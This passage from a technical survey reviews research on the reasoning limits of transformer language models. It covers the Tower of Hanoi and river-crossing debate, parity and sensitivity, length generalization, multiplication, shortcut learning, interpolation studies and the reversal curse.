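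Alex Lawsen's widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, listed the AI model Claude Opus as its first author and made three objections. Long solutions exceed the output limit, and models sometimes stopped listing moves because of the length. The river crossings with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, yet Apple scored models as failing them. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, models wrote one in under 5,000 tokens.

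The objection about impossible puzzles is right, and those cases should not count. The limit on output length can explain failures on the tallest towers, but not the collapse at ten disks. At roughly ten tokens a move, ten disks take about 10,000 tokens, well under the limit, while 13 disks take about 82,000. Writing a program shows that a model can state the procedure, but not that it can carry out the moves itself.

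Accumulating errors can make a gradual weakness look like a collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.7% of the time would solve the Tower of Hanoi in 68% of attempts with seven disks, 46% with eight and 5% with ten, even though its accuracy per move never changed. Accumulating errors can't explain the river crossing failures, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in some Tower of Hanoi puzzles but failed after about four in a river crossing whose solution takes 11. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the model had probably seen far more solutions to it than to river crossings.

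Later in 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of Apple's tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, to remove the obstacle of output length, but the models still failed at around eight disks. When given only river crossings that have a solution, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. This suggests that the river-crossing failures Apple reported came largely from including unsolvable puzzles, but that the Tower of Hanoi failures partly reflected a real limit of the models.

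Newer models and better harnesses have since gone much further at execution. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a table of numbers and a list of entries to add up, so the task required no planning. GPT-5 with reasoning carried out more than 1,000 steps in one response. The researchers also found that models without reasoning made more mistakes once their context contained earlier ones, so errors in a long chain are not independent.

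Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks without error in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used a small model without extended reasoning and made separate calls for each move, giving the model only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. They repeated the call for each move until one answer led by a set number of votes. If a single call is right 99.8% of the time and mistakes are independent, a required lead of three votes reduces the chance of a wrong move to about 1 in 124 million. The chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is then about 99%, compared with practically zero without voting. Since the researchers supplied the strategy, the experiment shows that a language model can execute a very long procedure, but does not test whether it can discover one.

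## Tasks a model could represent but training does not find

Proofs about what a transformer can compute usually use weights chosen by hand, whereas real models are trained by gradient descent. For some tasks, good weights exist but gradient descent rarely finds them. This causes optimisation error, which can look just like a limit of the architecture if we look only at the model's performance.

The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak set a transformer's weights by hand so that it computes parity, and found that training did not find such a solution. Recurrent networks, an older design, learn parity easily and can then compute it for longer strings than those they were trained on.

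### No credit for a partial solution

The string 10110 has three ones, so the answer is "odd". Suppose a half-trained model combines the first four bits perfectly and ignores the fifth. It has to give the same answer to 10110 and 10111, but one is odd and the other is even. The same happens with any first four bits, so the model is right exactly half the time, which is no better than guessing. An approximate count of the ones doesn't help either, because five-bit strings with two ones are as common as those with three, and they have opposite answers.

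Ignoring some of the bits reduces accuracy much less when the task is to decide whether a string has more ones than zeros. The table shows the best possible accuracy on five random bits for a model that uses only some of them.

| Bits used | More ones than zeros? | Odd number of ones? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 50% |
| 3 | 81% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Gradient descent can make progress on the middle column because using another bit or two soon lowers the loss. On the right-hand column, it has no useful gradient to follow until the model uses every bit correctly.

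### Why the right weights are so fragile

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the difficulty through sensitivity. A function's sensitivity on a string is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped alone. Averaged over all strings of n bits, sensitivity is n for parity, roughly √n for majority (whether there are more ones than zeros) and 1 for a function that returns the first bit.

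Attention works by averaging. If a head attends evenly to 1,000 bits, flipping one of them changes the share of ones by only 0.001, but it must reverse the model's answer for parity. The model therefore has to magnify tiny differences, which it can do with very large weights or through layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector to a standard size. When a vector's entries are almost equal, the rescaling divides by a number close to zero, which enlarges their small differences.

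Hahn and Rofin proved a lower bound on the magnification that a sensitive function requires:

C × (average of M²) ≥ S / √(n log n) − H/n

M is the combined magnification from layer normalisation, S is the average sensitivity, H is the number of attention heads, and C depends on the size of the weights. For parity, S = n, so the right side grows roughly as √(n / log n), or about sevenfold between 100 and 10,000 bits, while for majority it doesn't grow.

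Strong magnification relies on entries that nearly cancel, and a small random change to the weights spoils the cancellation. Hahn and Rofin proved that in a wide transformer that computes parity, even a tiny random change to the weights shifts the outputs by a mean squared amount of about 1 if the strings are long enough. With the two answers coded as +1 and −1, always outputting 0 would give about the same error. The weights that work therefore lie in a tiny region surrounded by weights that fail. Random starting weights are rarely near that region, and gradient descent tends to settle in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights matter less.

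Hahn and Rofin's experiments fit this account. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much small random changes to the weights altered the outputs. The effect rose steadily with length for parity and was orders of magnitude smaller for majority and the other simple functions. At 25 bits, the loss fell suddenly to zero just as the model became sensitive to these weight changes. So training can find the narrow region on short strings. They discarded runs that failed to learn, so these results describe the solutions but not how often training finds them.

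The theorem applies to very long inputs and to encoders, in which every position sees the whole string, whereas in most language models each position sees only earlier tokens. It also describes the loss landscape without showing how training moves through it. The preference for low sensitivity helps a model generalise well when the real rule is also insensitive to most small changes in the input.

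Yuan and colleagues attribute trouble with exact rules more broadly to a bias toward smooth functions in all neural networks, and conclude that more width or data cannot overcome it in long chains of operations. But recurrent networks can learn parity easily, which counts against such a general explanation. Transformers also do well if they write down the running parity after each bit. For 10110 this is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and each new symbol depends only on the latest bit and the previous result. Hahn and Rofin found that models trained this way were hardly fragile, even at around 300 bits.

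### The globality barrier

Parity is harder in a different way when only some of the bits count and the model must discover which. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) developed a measure that covers this case, called the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, combined with a count of how often each token appears, give usable information about the answer. For parity over a hidden set of k bits, where k is at most half the total, the globality degree is k. When every bit counts, the token counts alone determine the answer, so this measure does not explain why ordinary parity is hard, and Hahn and Rofin's argument is still needed.

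Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to beat guessing only if the globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. They tested this on loops of links. Suppose a prompt asks whether a traveller can get from A to E and lists one-way links between six stations: A→D, F→E, B→A, C→F, D→B and E→C. The links from A lead to D, then B, then back to A, so the answer is no. The general task has either two loops of n stations or one loop of 2n. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so a model that combines fewer than n links learns nothing about the answer.

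A transformer doesn't need many layers for this, since repeated doubling covers seven links in three rounds. But a model with 10 million weights failed to learn the task at n = 7 or above within 100,000 training steps. Each step used 512 new examples, over 51 million in total, so a shortage of data was not the cause. Abbe and colleagues, who tried models of up to 85 million weights, found that training time rose roughly exponentially with n. On random networks of links, a transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 steps, but it apparently used shortcuts such as the number of links at each point, so testing only on those networks would have hidden the failure.

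The general conjecture is unproved. Abbe and colleagues proved that learning fails for a variant with three loops, under technical assumptions about the starting weights and the precision of training. They extended the proof to models that can write intermediate tokens but receive no direct feedback on them, so being able to write them is not enough by itself. Both proofs assume random starting weights. Pretraining already includes many worked solutions, so rewarding a pretrained model only for correct final answers is a different and probably easier problem.

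### Supervised steps restore the signal

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) analyzes how intermediate steps change the gradient. In its largest test, the answer is the parity of a hidden set of 32 bits out of 64. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ such sets, and the parities of any two are uncorrelated over random strings. An earlier theorem that the paper builds on implies that the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden set is typically less than a billionth of the gradient's possible size. Single-precision numbers keep only about seven significant digits, so rounding error can be larger than that part.

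The data still contain enough information to identify the set. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, can do it from roughly as many examples as there are bits. It compares examples with one another, whereas ordinary gradient descent averages over them. The proof that gradient methods fail assumes worst-case errors in the gradient, so it doesn't cover every way of training a network.

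Now suppose the training data shows the parity of 16 pairs of bits, then the parity of pairs of those results, and so on up to the answer. Each of the 31 results depends on two earlier symbols. If bits are coded as +1 and −1, multiplying a result by those two symbols always gives +1. With a wrong pair, the product is +1 half the time and −1 otherwise, so its average over 100,000 examples is within about 0.003 of zero. The right pair now stands out from about two thousand possible pairs of bits. Kim and Suzuki proved that, with enough examples, a single gradient update can find the right pairs at every step.

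The proof uses a simplified model with a single layer, attention that depends only on position, and a feed-forward step already built to compute the parity of two bits. It shows that intermediate steps make it easy to find which bits matter, but it does not show that a general transformer would learn everything else as quickly.

Experiments with 100,000 strings showed how the steps have to enter training:

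- A model trained only on final answers learned nothing, and using several layers did not help.
- A model graded on every step, but reading its own earlier steps during training, improved on the steps and never on the answer, because early mistakes corrupted later ones.
- A model that read the correct earlier steps during training solved the task.
- A model that read its own steps also solved it when a filter blocked each later stage until the stage before it was working.

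### Learning to multiply four-digit numbers

Written steps give a model both extra passes through its layers and a better training signal. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects by removing the steps before the test. They trained two-layer transformers with four attention heads per layer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers, using 80,800 examples with the digits written from right to left.

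Models trained only on questions and answers got about 81% of digits right but under 1% of whole answers. A model with 12 layers and eight heads did no better. Accuracy on the training examples was also about 1%, so the models were underfitting. They quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the product, and later the third from the right, but never learned the other four.

Those middle digits depend on many parts of the input. The fourth digit from the right, for example, requires ten products of digit pairs, plus the resulting carries. A model that has learned only part of this combination gets little of the feedback that would lead it to the rest.

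The successful model first trained on examples that included the full written calculation. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the calculation, until only the question and the answer remained. The model then solved all 1,000 test problems without writing any steps.

Bai and colleagues examined how it did this. In the first layer, each head attended to one digit from each number, and the model stored information about their product at that position. In the second layer, heads retrieved the stored products needed to calculate the current digit of the answer. For the third digit from the right, these are the three products in the hundreds column and the products that determine the carry into it. The researchers could also recover each column's running total much more accurately from this model's internal vectors than from the failed model's.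 This model's vectors for the ten digits formed two parallel pentagons, with the even digits at the corners of one and the odd digits at the corners of the other.

Bai and colleagues therefore added a second loss that trained two of the attention heads to predict the running totals in long multiplication. For 23 × 45, the ones column gives 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves 5 and carries 1. The tens column gives 2 × 5 + 3 × 4 + 1 = 23, which leaves 3 and carries 2. The hundreds column gives 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, which leaves 0 and carries 1, so the answer is 1035 and the running totals are 15, 23, 10 and 1. With this loss, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy with no written calculations in its training data.

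Suitable weights therefore existed in a very small transformer, and six times as many layers had not helped training find them. But someone had to know which intermediate quantities to reward. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to writing numbers as a single line of digits. If the products are laid out in a grid, a network with 321 weights can multiply by repeating a rule that uses only nearby cells. The two explanations are compatible, since the grid builds in what the extra loss taught. But a general language model receives all its problems as a line of tokens, so a special layout for each task is not a general remedy.

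### Which skills transfer to longer inputs

A model can learn a task perfectly at the lengths it trains on and still fail on longer ones. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal account of when this happens, using C-RASP, a small programming language designed to resemble what attention does easily. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet some condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. It can use position only in limited ways, such as looking a fixed distance back or telling odd positions from even ones.

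| Task | C-RASP program exists? |
|---|---|
| Are there more ones than zeros? | Yes |
| Are the brackets balanced? (one kind of bracket) | Yes |
| Copy a string in which no symbol repeats | Yes |
| Copy any string | No |
| Is the number of ones even? | No |
| Add two numbers of any length | No |
| In a string of a's, b's and e's, is the last letter other than e a b? | No |

Copying shows why the use of position matters. If every symbol is different, the model can search the original for the symbol it has just written and copy the next one, but if a symbol appears three times, it must also track which occurrence it has reached. Similarly, the few-layer shortcut for carrying digits in addition relies on telling every position apart, which C-RASP doesn't allow.

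Huang and colleagues proved that if a task has a C-RASP program, an idealised learner will eventually generalise to inputs twice as long as those it has seen. This learner chooses the simplest transformer that fits every input up to the training length, meaning the one with few layers, small weights and little purely position-based attention between distant tokens. Only finitely many algorithms are that simple, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so once the training inputs are long enough, only correct ones fit them all.

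They then trained ordinary transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The predictions held across eight algorithmic tasks and 17 simple formal languages. The models generalised to longer inputs on the 13 languages that have a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. All these tasks are in TC0, so circuit complexity alone would not have predicted which ones the models would generalise on.

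The guarantee doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) points out that earlier results of this kind hold only in the limit, and that scaling laws may predict a model's loss but not whether it copes with longer inputs. The mix of lengths in training also matters. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) finds that "a few long strings can beat many short ones", as its subtitle puts it.

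Training a model on intermediate steps doesn't guarantee that it will handle longer problems. When Abbe and colleagues trained a model to write out its path around a loop, with the two stations six links apart, it became perfect at that distance but failed at twelve. It did succeed at longer distances when they hid every written step except the latest from it, which made each step the same problem whatever the total length. With this method, models trained on up to 30 bits computed parity for 50 to 55 bits, and models trained to add numbers of up to 10 digits could add numbers of up to 18. A less natural input format extended addition from 4 digits to 26. These gains still fall well short of a rule that works at any length.

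### What position encoding can fix

Models struggle with inputs longer than those they were trained on partly because of how they represent position. With learned absolute encodings, the vector for position 101 stays untrained if every training input has 100 tokens or fewer. Huang and colleagues avoided this by starting their training inputs at random positions. Relative schemes such as rotary encoding avoid it by using the distances between tokens.

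In 27 pairs of small transformers that differed only in position encoding, Zhang and colleagues found that rotary encoding beat absolute encoding in 25. They also renumbered the positions in prompts to public pretrained models, so that the same text appeared to start later. A shift of 256 positions lowered the accuracy of models with absolute encodings by up to 52 percentage points. Accuracy changed by at most 0.03 points in models with rotary encoding or with ALiBi, which reduces attention in proportion to distance.

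Unlike a moved prompt, a longer prompt contains distances between tokens that never came up in training, and rotary encoding doesn't automatically handle those. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* cites evidence that rotary encoding behaves in practice like a set of look-ups at fixed distances, and may make transfer to longer inputs worse. Because results depend heavily on the position encoding, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) trains a model on every task with each of nine encodings, at three sizes.

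### Whether pretraining removes the weaknesses

Nearly all the models in these experiments were small and started from random weights. Large language models start a new task with weights already trained on huge amounts of text, so these results may not apply to them. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) gives some evidence that pretraining matters. Models pretrained on simple procedures did better when they later learned algorithmic tasks, and adding noise to the pretrained weights steadily reduced the benefit. On tasks such as addition, shuffling the weights within each layer also greatly reduced it, so the benefit there depended on the weights' precise arrangement and not just on their typical size.

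*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested four pretrained models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. The tasks were copying a string, forwards or backwards, and finding the symbol just before or just after a given one. Some strings contained repeats, and for those the model had to use either the first or the last occurrence.

The results on strings of 10 to 50 symbols did not match the C-RASP theory. The models copied strings with repeats almost perfectly, although C-RASP has no program for that. They did poorly at finding what follows the first occurrence of a symbol, although C-RASP has a program for it. Every model was also better at looking forwards than backwards, while the theory treats the two directions as equally hard. Ordinary text probably gives a model far more practice at continuing a passage than at reversing one.

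As predicted, the models sometimes inserted, dropped or changed words when copying longer passages of randomised mock Latin (about 500 tokens). These errors almost always began at words that appear more than once with different text after them. According to the theory, copying is ambiguous at these points. The models copied recent scientific papers perfectly, presumably because meaning helped them track their position. Such mistakes could still matter when a model copies strings with no meaning to help it, such as DNA sequences or security keys.

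To separate the effects of pretraining from those of the architecture, Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights on each task, using inputs of up to 100 tokens, and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. The gap between forward and backward tasks largely disappeared. Fine-tuning had strengthened the attention heads that look up the preceding symbol, and disabling those heads destroyed backward copying but left forward copying intact. At the longer lengths, the model was perfect on every task that has a C-RASP program, but its accuracy fell on the four that don't: copying repeated symbols and using the last occurrence, each in both directions.

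Veitsman and colleagues conclude that pretraining cannot change the architecture's basic biases. Their evidence is strongest for one fairly small model with absolute position encodings. They acknowledge that the problem may matter less for models trained on very long contexts, since fewer real inputs would exceed the training length.

### What size changes

Some of these failures shrink as models grow. When transformers learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, the length of sequence they could handle reliably grew with the number of layers, much as theory predicted. Scale may also help with multiplication. Bai and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a fine-tuned model with 2 billion weights levelled off at 95% accuracy, although it differed from their models in training as well as size. Even after gains like these, models tend to fail on longer or harder inputs.

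Making models larger helped little when the training signal was the problem. Extra layers did not enable models to learn four-digit multiplication or parity over a hidden set of bits, but supervising the intermediate results did. Backward retrieval lagged even in the model with 70 billion weights, while a smaller model learned it after training directly on the task.

Models fail most persistently at finding the latest of several matching items and at copying repetitive text exactly, when inputs are longer than those in training. Neither pretraining nor fine-tuning removed these failures in GPT-2. Software around a model can often avoid such weaknesses by giving the model less to do at once. Zhang and colleagues tested eight open-weight language models on tool calls nested eight levels deep. The models got between 1% and 15% right when they handled all the levels together, and between 43%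 and 99% when they handled one level at a time.

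## What models learn from narrow data

In the multiplication and hidden-parity experiments, the data were enough to determine the right rule, but training did not find it. Narrow data causes a different failure, in which the model learns a rule that fits every training example but gives wrong answers outside the training data.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a model has to learn to reverse words, and trains on the first three words in this table.

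| Word | Reverse all the letters | Swap the first and last letters |
|---|---|---|
| on | no | no |
| cat | tac | tac |
| feet | teef | teef |
| star | rats | rtas |

Both rules fit all three training words. The rules give the same result for every word of two or three letters, so a million more short words wouldn't help the model choose between them. More words like "feet", whose middle letters are the same, wouldn't help either, but a single example like "star" rules out the swap.

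Usually far more than two rules fit the data. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations. If a dataset gives the right answer for 1,000 of them, each of the other 24 answers could be yes or no, so 2²⁴ rules (about 16.8 million) fit the data perfectly. The model's inductive bias determines which rule it learns, and this may not be the one its developers intended.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on new examples from the training source but fails on examples that differ from them in some way. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars and moons apart. The intended rule uses shape, but each shape appears only in certain parts of the training pictures, so a rule based on position fits equally well. More test pictures from the same source can't show which rule the network learned, but pictures with the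 shapes in new places showed that it relied on position.

### The claim that models only interpolate

Some critics think language models never do more than this kind of pattern matching. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots" that recombine text from their training data. The strongest form of this claim is that a model can only interpolate, meaning that it always answers a new question based on how similar the question is to training examples. If so, a bigger model or a longer chain of thought would not extend what it can do, and only broader training data would help.

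The claim is hard to test on commercial models, because few people outside the companies know what the training data contains. It also depends on how similarity is measured, since any correct answer can look like interpolation under a suitable measure. Gray points out that to design such a measure, someone must already know the answer, so a fair test has to fix the measure in advance. Three recent studies deal with both problems by training small models on data the researchers made themselves.

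### The chain-of-thought "mirage"

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned two operations. "Shift" (my label in the table) replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and "rotate" moves the first letter of the string to the end. Each problem named two operations, and the model wrote out the result of the first before giving its answer.

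| Operations | String after the first, from ABCD | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shift, then shift | NOPQ | ABCD |
| Shift, then rotate | NOPQ | OPQN |
| Rotate, then shift | BCDA | OPQN |
| Rotate, then rotate | BCDA | CDAB |

The models solved every problem whose combination of operations had appeared in training, but after training on the first three combinations, they solved only 0.01% of problems with the fourth. They wrote the correct intermediate string every time and then gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues report that when models faced an unseen combination, they tended to follow the most similar one from training.

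Models trained only on "shift, then rotate" showed the opposite pattern on "rotate, then shift", with every answer right and every intermediate string wrong. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the answer, as the middle rows of the table show, so a model that ignored the instruction and repeated its training routine would get exactly these scores. With only one combination in the training data, the models had never needed to read the instruction.

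The models scored 0% in two further conditions, but these results are less informative. The test problems used an operation that the training data neither showed nor defined, so no learner could have solved them.

Models also failed when length or format changed. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, often adding or dropping letters so their written steps matched the length seen in training. Inserting a stray token into a problem hurt performance more than deleting or replacing one. Noise in the letters or the names of the operations hurt performance more than noise in the rest of the prompt.

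Models of different sizes failed in similar ways, but they generally learned an unseen combination quickly when only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning examples came from it. This suggests that poor coverage in the training data caused the failures, since so little extra data would not have removed a structural limit.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound on the error a model makes on test problems:

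R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

R_train is the average loss on n training examples, B is the largest possible loss, and Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It limits how badly a model can do when Δ is small, but it doesn't show that a model must fail when Δ is large. With no overlap, the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss, so every possible loss satisfies it.

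The experiment shows that a model's written steps can look like reasoning when the model is repeating a routine. It is weaker evidence about reasoning in general, because a model that has seen only three combinations can treat each as a separate task. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their strings are less rich than natural language, and that nobody can measure how far a test problem is from a commercial model's undisclosed training data.

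### Programs unlike the training programs

In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) used much more varied data. They enumerated about 7 million short programs that turn one number into another, using up to six operations such as addition, division, sine and square root. Given 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs, a model had to write a program that turned each input into its output. Each training set had a million programs, and the test programs were never among them.

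The researchers measured the distance between programs in two ways. Programs are close in behaviour if their graphs have similar shapes, and close in structure if their code contains similar fragments. For each measure, they trained models on programs from the central 80% of the space, then tested them on unseen programs from the same region and from the outer 20%. The table gives the share the models solved on a single attempt.

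| What was new in the outer region | Central region | Outer region |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Structure | 18.8% | 13.0% |

New behaviour did not reduce the models' success. They could combine familiar pieces of code to produce graphs unlike any in training, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the claim that models only interpolate between training examples. New structure reduced their success by six percentage points, a relative drop of about 30%. Some of that drop may have occurred because programs with unusual structures are harder to find, whatever the training data.

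The choice of training programs also affected the results. Models trained on programs with evenly spread behaviour solved 30.5% of test programs chosen in the same way, but about 10% of those chosen in other ways. When the training programs varied in both behaviour and structure, models solved about 19% of each of the three test sets.

Success rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, so each equal gain required multiplying compute by the same factor. If a tenfold increase added five percentage points, for example, going from 20% to 40% would take 10,000 times as much. The same relation held for programs from the training region, so it isn't specific to going beyond the data. The models also had only two to eight layers, and a straight line over that range may not continue. Both points weaken the case Voigt and colleagues make for a bottleneck in the architecture. The gap in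 success between familiar and new structures widened as compute grew, which is stronger evidence of a lasting weakness.

When the test programs came from a different distribution, the ones the models solved were closer on average to the training data than the ones they failed. Voigt and colleagues therefore describe the models' generalisation as "fuzzy behavioral retrieval". This is only a correlation, and closeness made almost no difference for the models with the most varied training data. Voigt and colleagues also note that their models could not write out intermediate reasoning, and that short arithmetic programs are less complex than real software.

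### A task that interpolation cannot solve

Gray's exclusive-or experiment, which hid the answer for one of eight three-bit patterns, tests the claim from the other side. Of the seven visible patterns, three differ from the hidden one in one bit, three in two bits and one in all three. Patterns at an odd distance have the opposite answer. If examples at distances 1, 2 and 3 get weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the net vote for the correct answer is

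3w₂ − 3w₁ − w₃

This cannot be positive if nearer examples count at least as much as farther ones. Gray proves similar results for several standard methods, including decision trees and Gaussian processes. The transformers that recovered the hidden answer must therefore have done something else.

The models needed a particular kind of training signal. In an easier version, with 24 visible patterns and eight hidden ones, all ten runs succeeded when the model fed its predicted probabilities into its next prediction. Only one run in ten succeeded when the model first rounded those probabilities to 0 or 1. With a single prediction step, no runs succeeded, and accuracy on the hidden patterns was 63%, about what a constant guess would score. Language models do not normally train by passing probabilities forward in this way, so this experiment alone is little evidence about them.

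A second experiment used ordinary next-token training. Each problem applied two of seven operators to whole numbers, and the model had to work out the two operators from the inputs and the result, then apply them to a new number. Gray withheld one of the 49 ordered pairs of operators from training. On the four withheld pairs analysed in detail, the model solved between 28% and 73% of problems. Nearest-neighbour prediction scored 0%, and the best similarity-based method reached 18%. Without written intermediate steps, the model's scores fell to between 6% and 33%.

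Gray's models had seen 48 of 49 combinations, while those of Zhao and colleagues had seen three of four. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the contrast fits the idea that a model is more likely to learn the parts when it has many combinations to learn. Gray describes the work as a proof of possibility. It doesn't show that any particular language model learns this way, or that further scaling will keep bringing improvement indefinitely.

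### Common and rare tasks

Even a model trained on the whole web has narrow data for some tasks. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on rare versions of common tasks. One task was to decode a message in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded one sentence correctly with a shift of 13 but got the same sentence wrong with a shift of 12.

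GPT-4 also did better when the correct answer was a likely sequence of words. It decoded 51% of messages with likely answers and 13% of those with unlikely ones. When reversing lists of words, it was right 97% and 53% of the time. Both tasks have a single correct answer that doesn't depend on how common the words are.

This pattern makes sense for a system that learned by predicting text. Suppose a model's decoding favours the right word over another by two to one, but the other word is ten times more common in that context. Together, the two kinds of evidence favour the wrong word by five to one. If the decoding favoured the right word by a thousand to one, the combined evidence would favour it by a hundred to one. More reliable calculation should therefore reduce the effect without removing the bias toward common words.

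OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, fits this expectation. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that the model did almost equally well on common and rare versions of the original tasks. For acronyms, it scored 100% when using the first letter of each word and 99.9% when using the second. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks returned on harder problems. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order.

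Better instructions can also help. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method that generates instructions for a task and found the largest gains on uncommon cipher shifts. The instructions may have helped by explaining what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. They did not change the models' weights, so the models must already have been able to carry out at least some of the steps they had been getting wrong.

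### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When the description came first in training, the largest model supplied the right name for 96.7% of prompts that gave the description. When the name had come first, it scored 0% on such prompts and gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Neither using a larger model nor training on paraphrases in the same order improved the result.

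GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could identify the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. However, the model could easily reverse a fact if it was in the prompt.

Next-token training explains much of the reversal curse. Learning "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but it need not raise the probability of A after B. More text helps only if it states the fact in the other order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens because most facts are rare. Their remedy is to train on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping the words within names and other chosen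 phrases in their normal order.

The reversal has to be valid. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two names in a sentence often changes its meaning. The reverse of "Alice is Bob's mother" is "Bob is Alice's child", and a model that instead learned "Bob is Alice's mother" would be making a different mistake.

Changing the training objective can remove much of the failure. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks, compared with 0% for Llama. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that BERT-Large, also trained to fill in blanks, reversed 86% of facts about fictional celebrities. Gemma 3, a next-token model more than ten times as large, reversed 45% after being trained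 to restore missing words.

Both methods failed completely if training never required the model to predict the first item in a fact. Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. The internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple linear test found no consistent relation between them. Coda-Forno and colleagues caution that a more complicated relation could exist.

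Two other studies kept next-token training and changed the data. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) had a model write rephrasings and reversals of its training facts, then trained on those too. Accuracy on the celebrity reversals rose from near zero to almost perfect. Plain fine-tuning also produced some correct reversals when the facts were part of a larger body of related knowledge, perhaps because other facts pointed to the same answer.

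In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights on facts like "Alice's husband is Bob" and sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", but not on reversed facts like "Bob's wife is Alice". The model then gave the wife's name correctly about half the time, up from almost never. It first learned the shortcut of repeating the name in the question, so that Bob's wife was "Bob", and this shortcut competed with the right rule for the rest of training. Accuracy was nearly 100% for names of one token and about 10% for names of three tokens.

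Ma and colleagues also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, even a one-layer transformer learns the reversed facts when trained on such data with gradient descent. The reversal curse is therefore not a structural limit. Some architectural changes also overcome it, but *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) acknowledges that its designs rely heavily on human knowledge of the task.

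Reasoning before answering helps less with pure reversals than with other inferences. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to recall and combine facts in a chain of thought. The model became much better at inferences that link several facts, including on a second set of facts not covered by this reasoning training. Adding rephrased and reversed facts to the training data gave no benefit on that second set. For pure reversals, the model had to recall names one by one and check each against the description. Its accuracy on a single attempt stayed low, even though the dataset had only 120 names.

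### From small models to large ones

Successes and failures in small models have different implications for large language models. Large language models contain the same components as Gray's transformers, so their architecture doesn't confine them to interpolation. Gray suggests that ordinary text provides far more indirect evidence about hidden rules than these small tasks do, but that the evidence is noisier.

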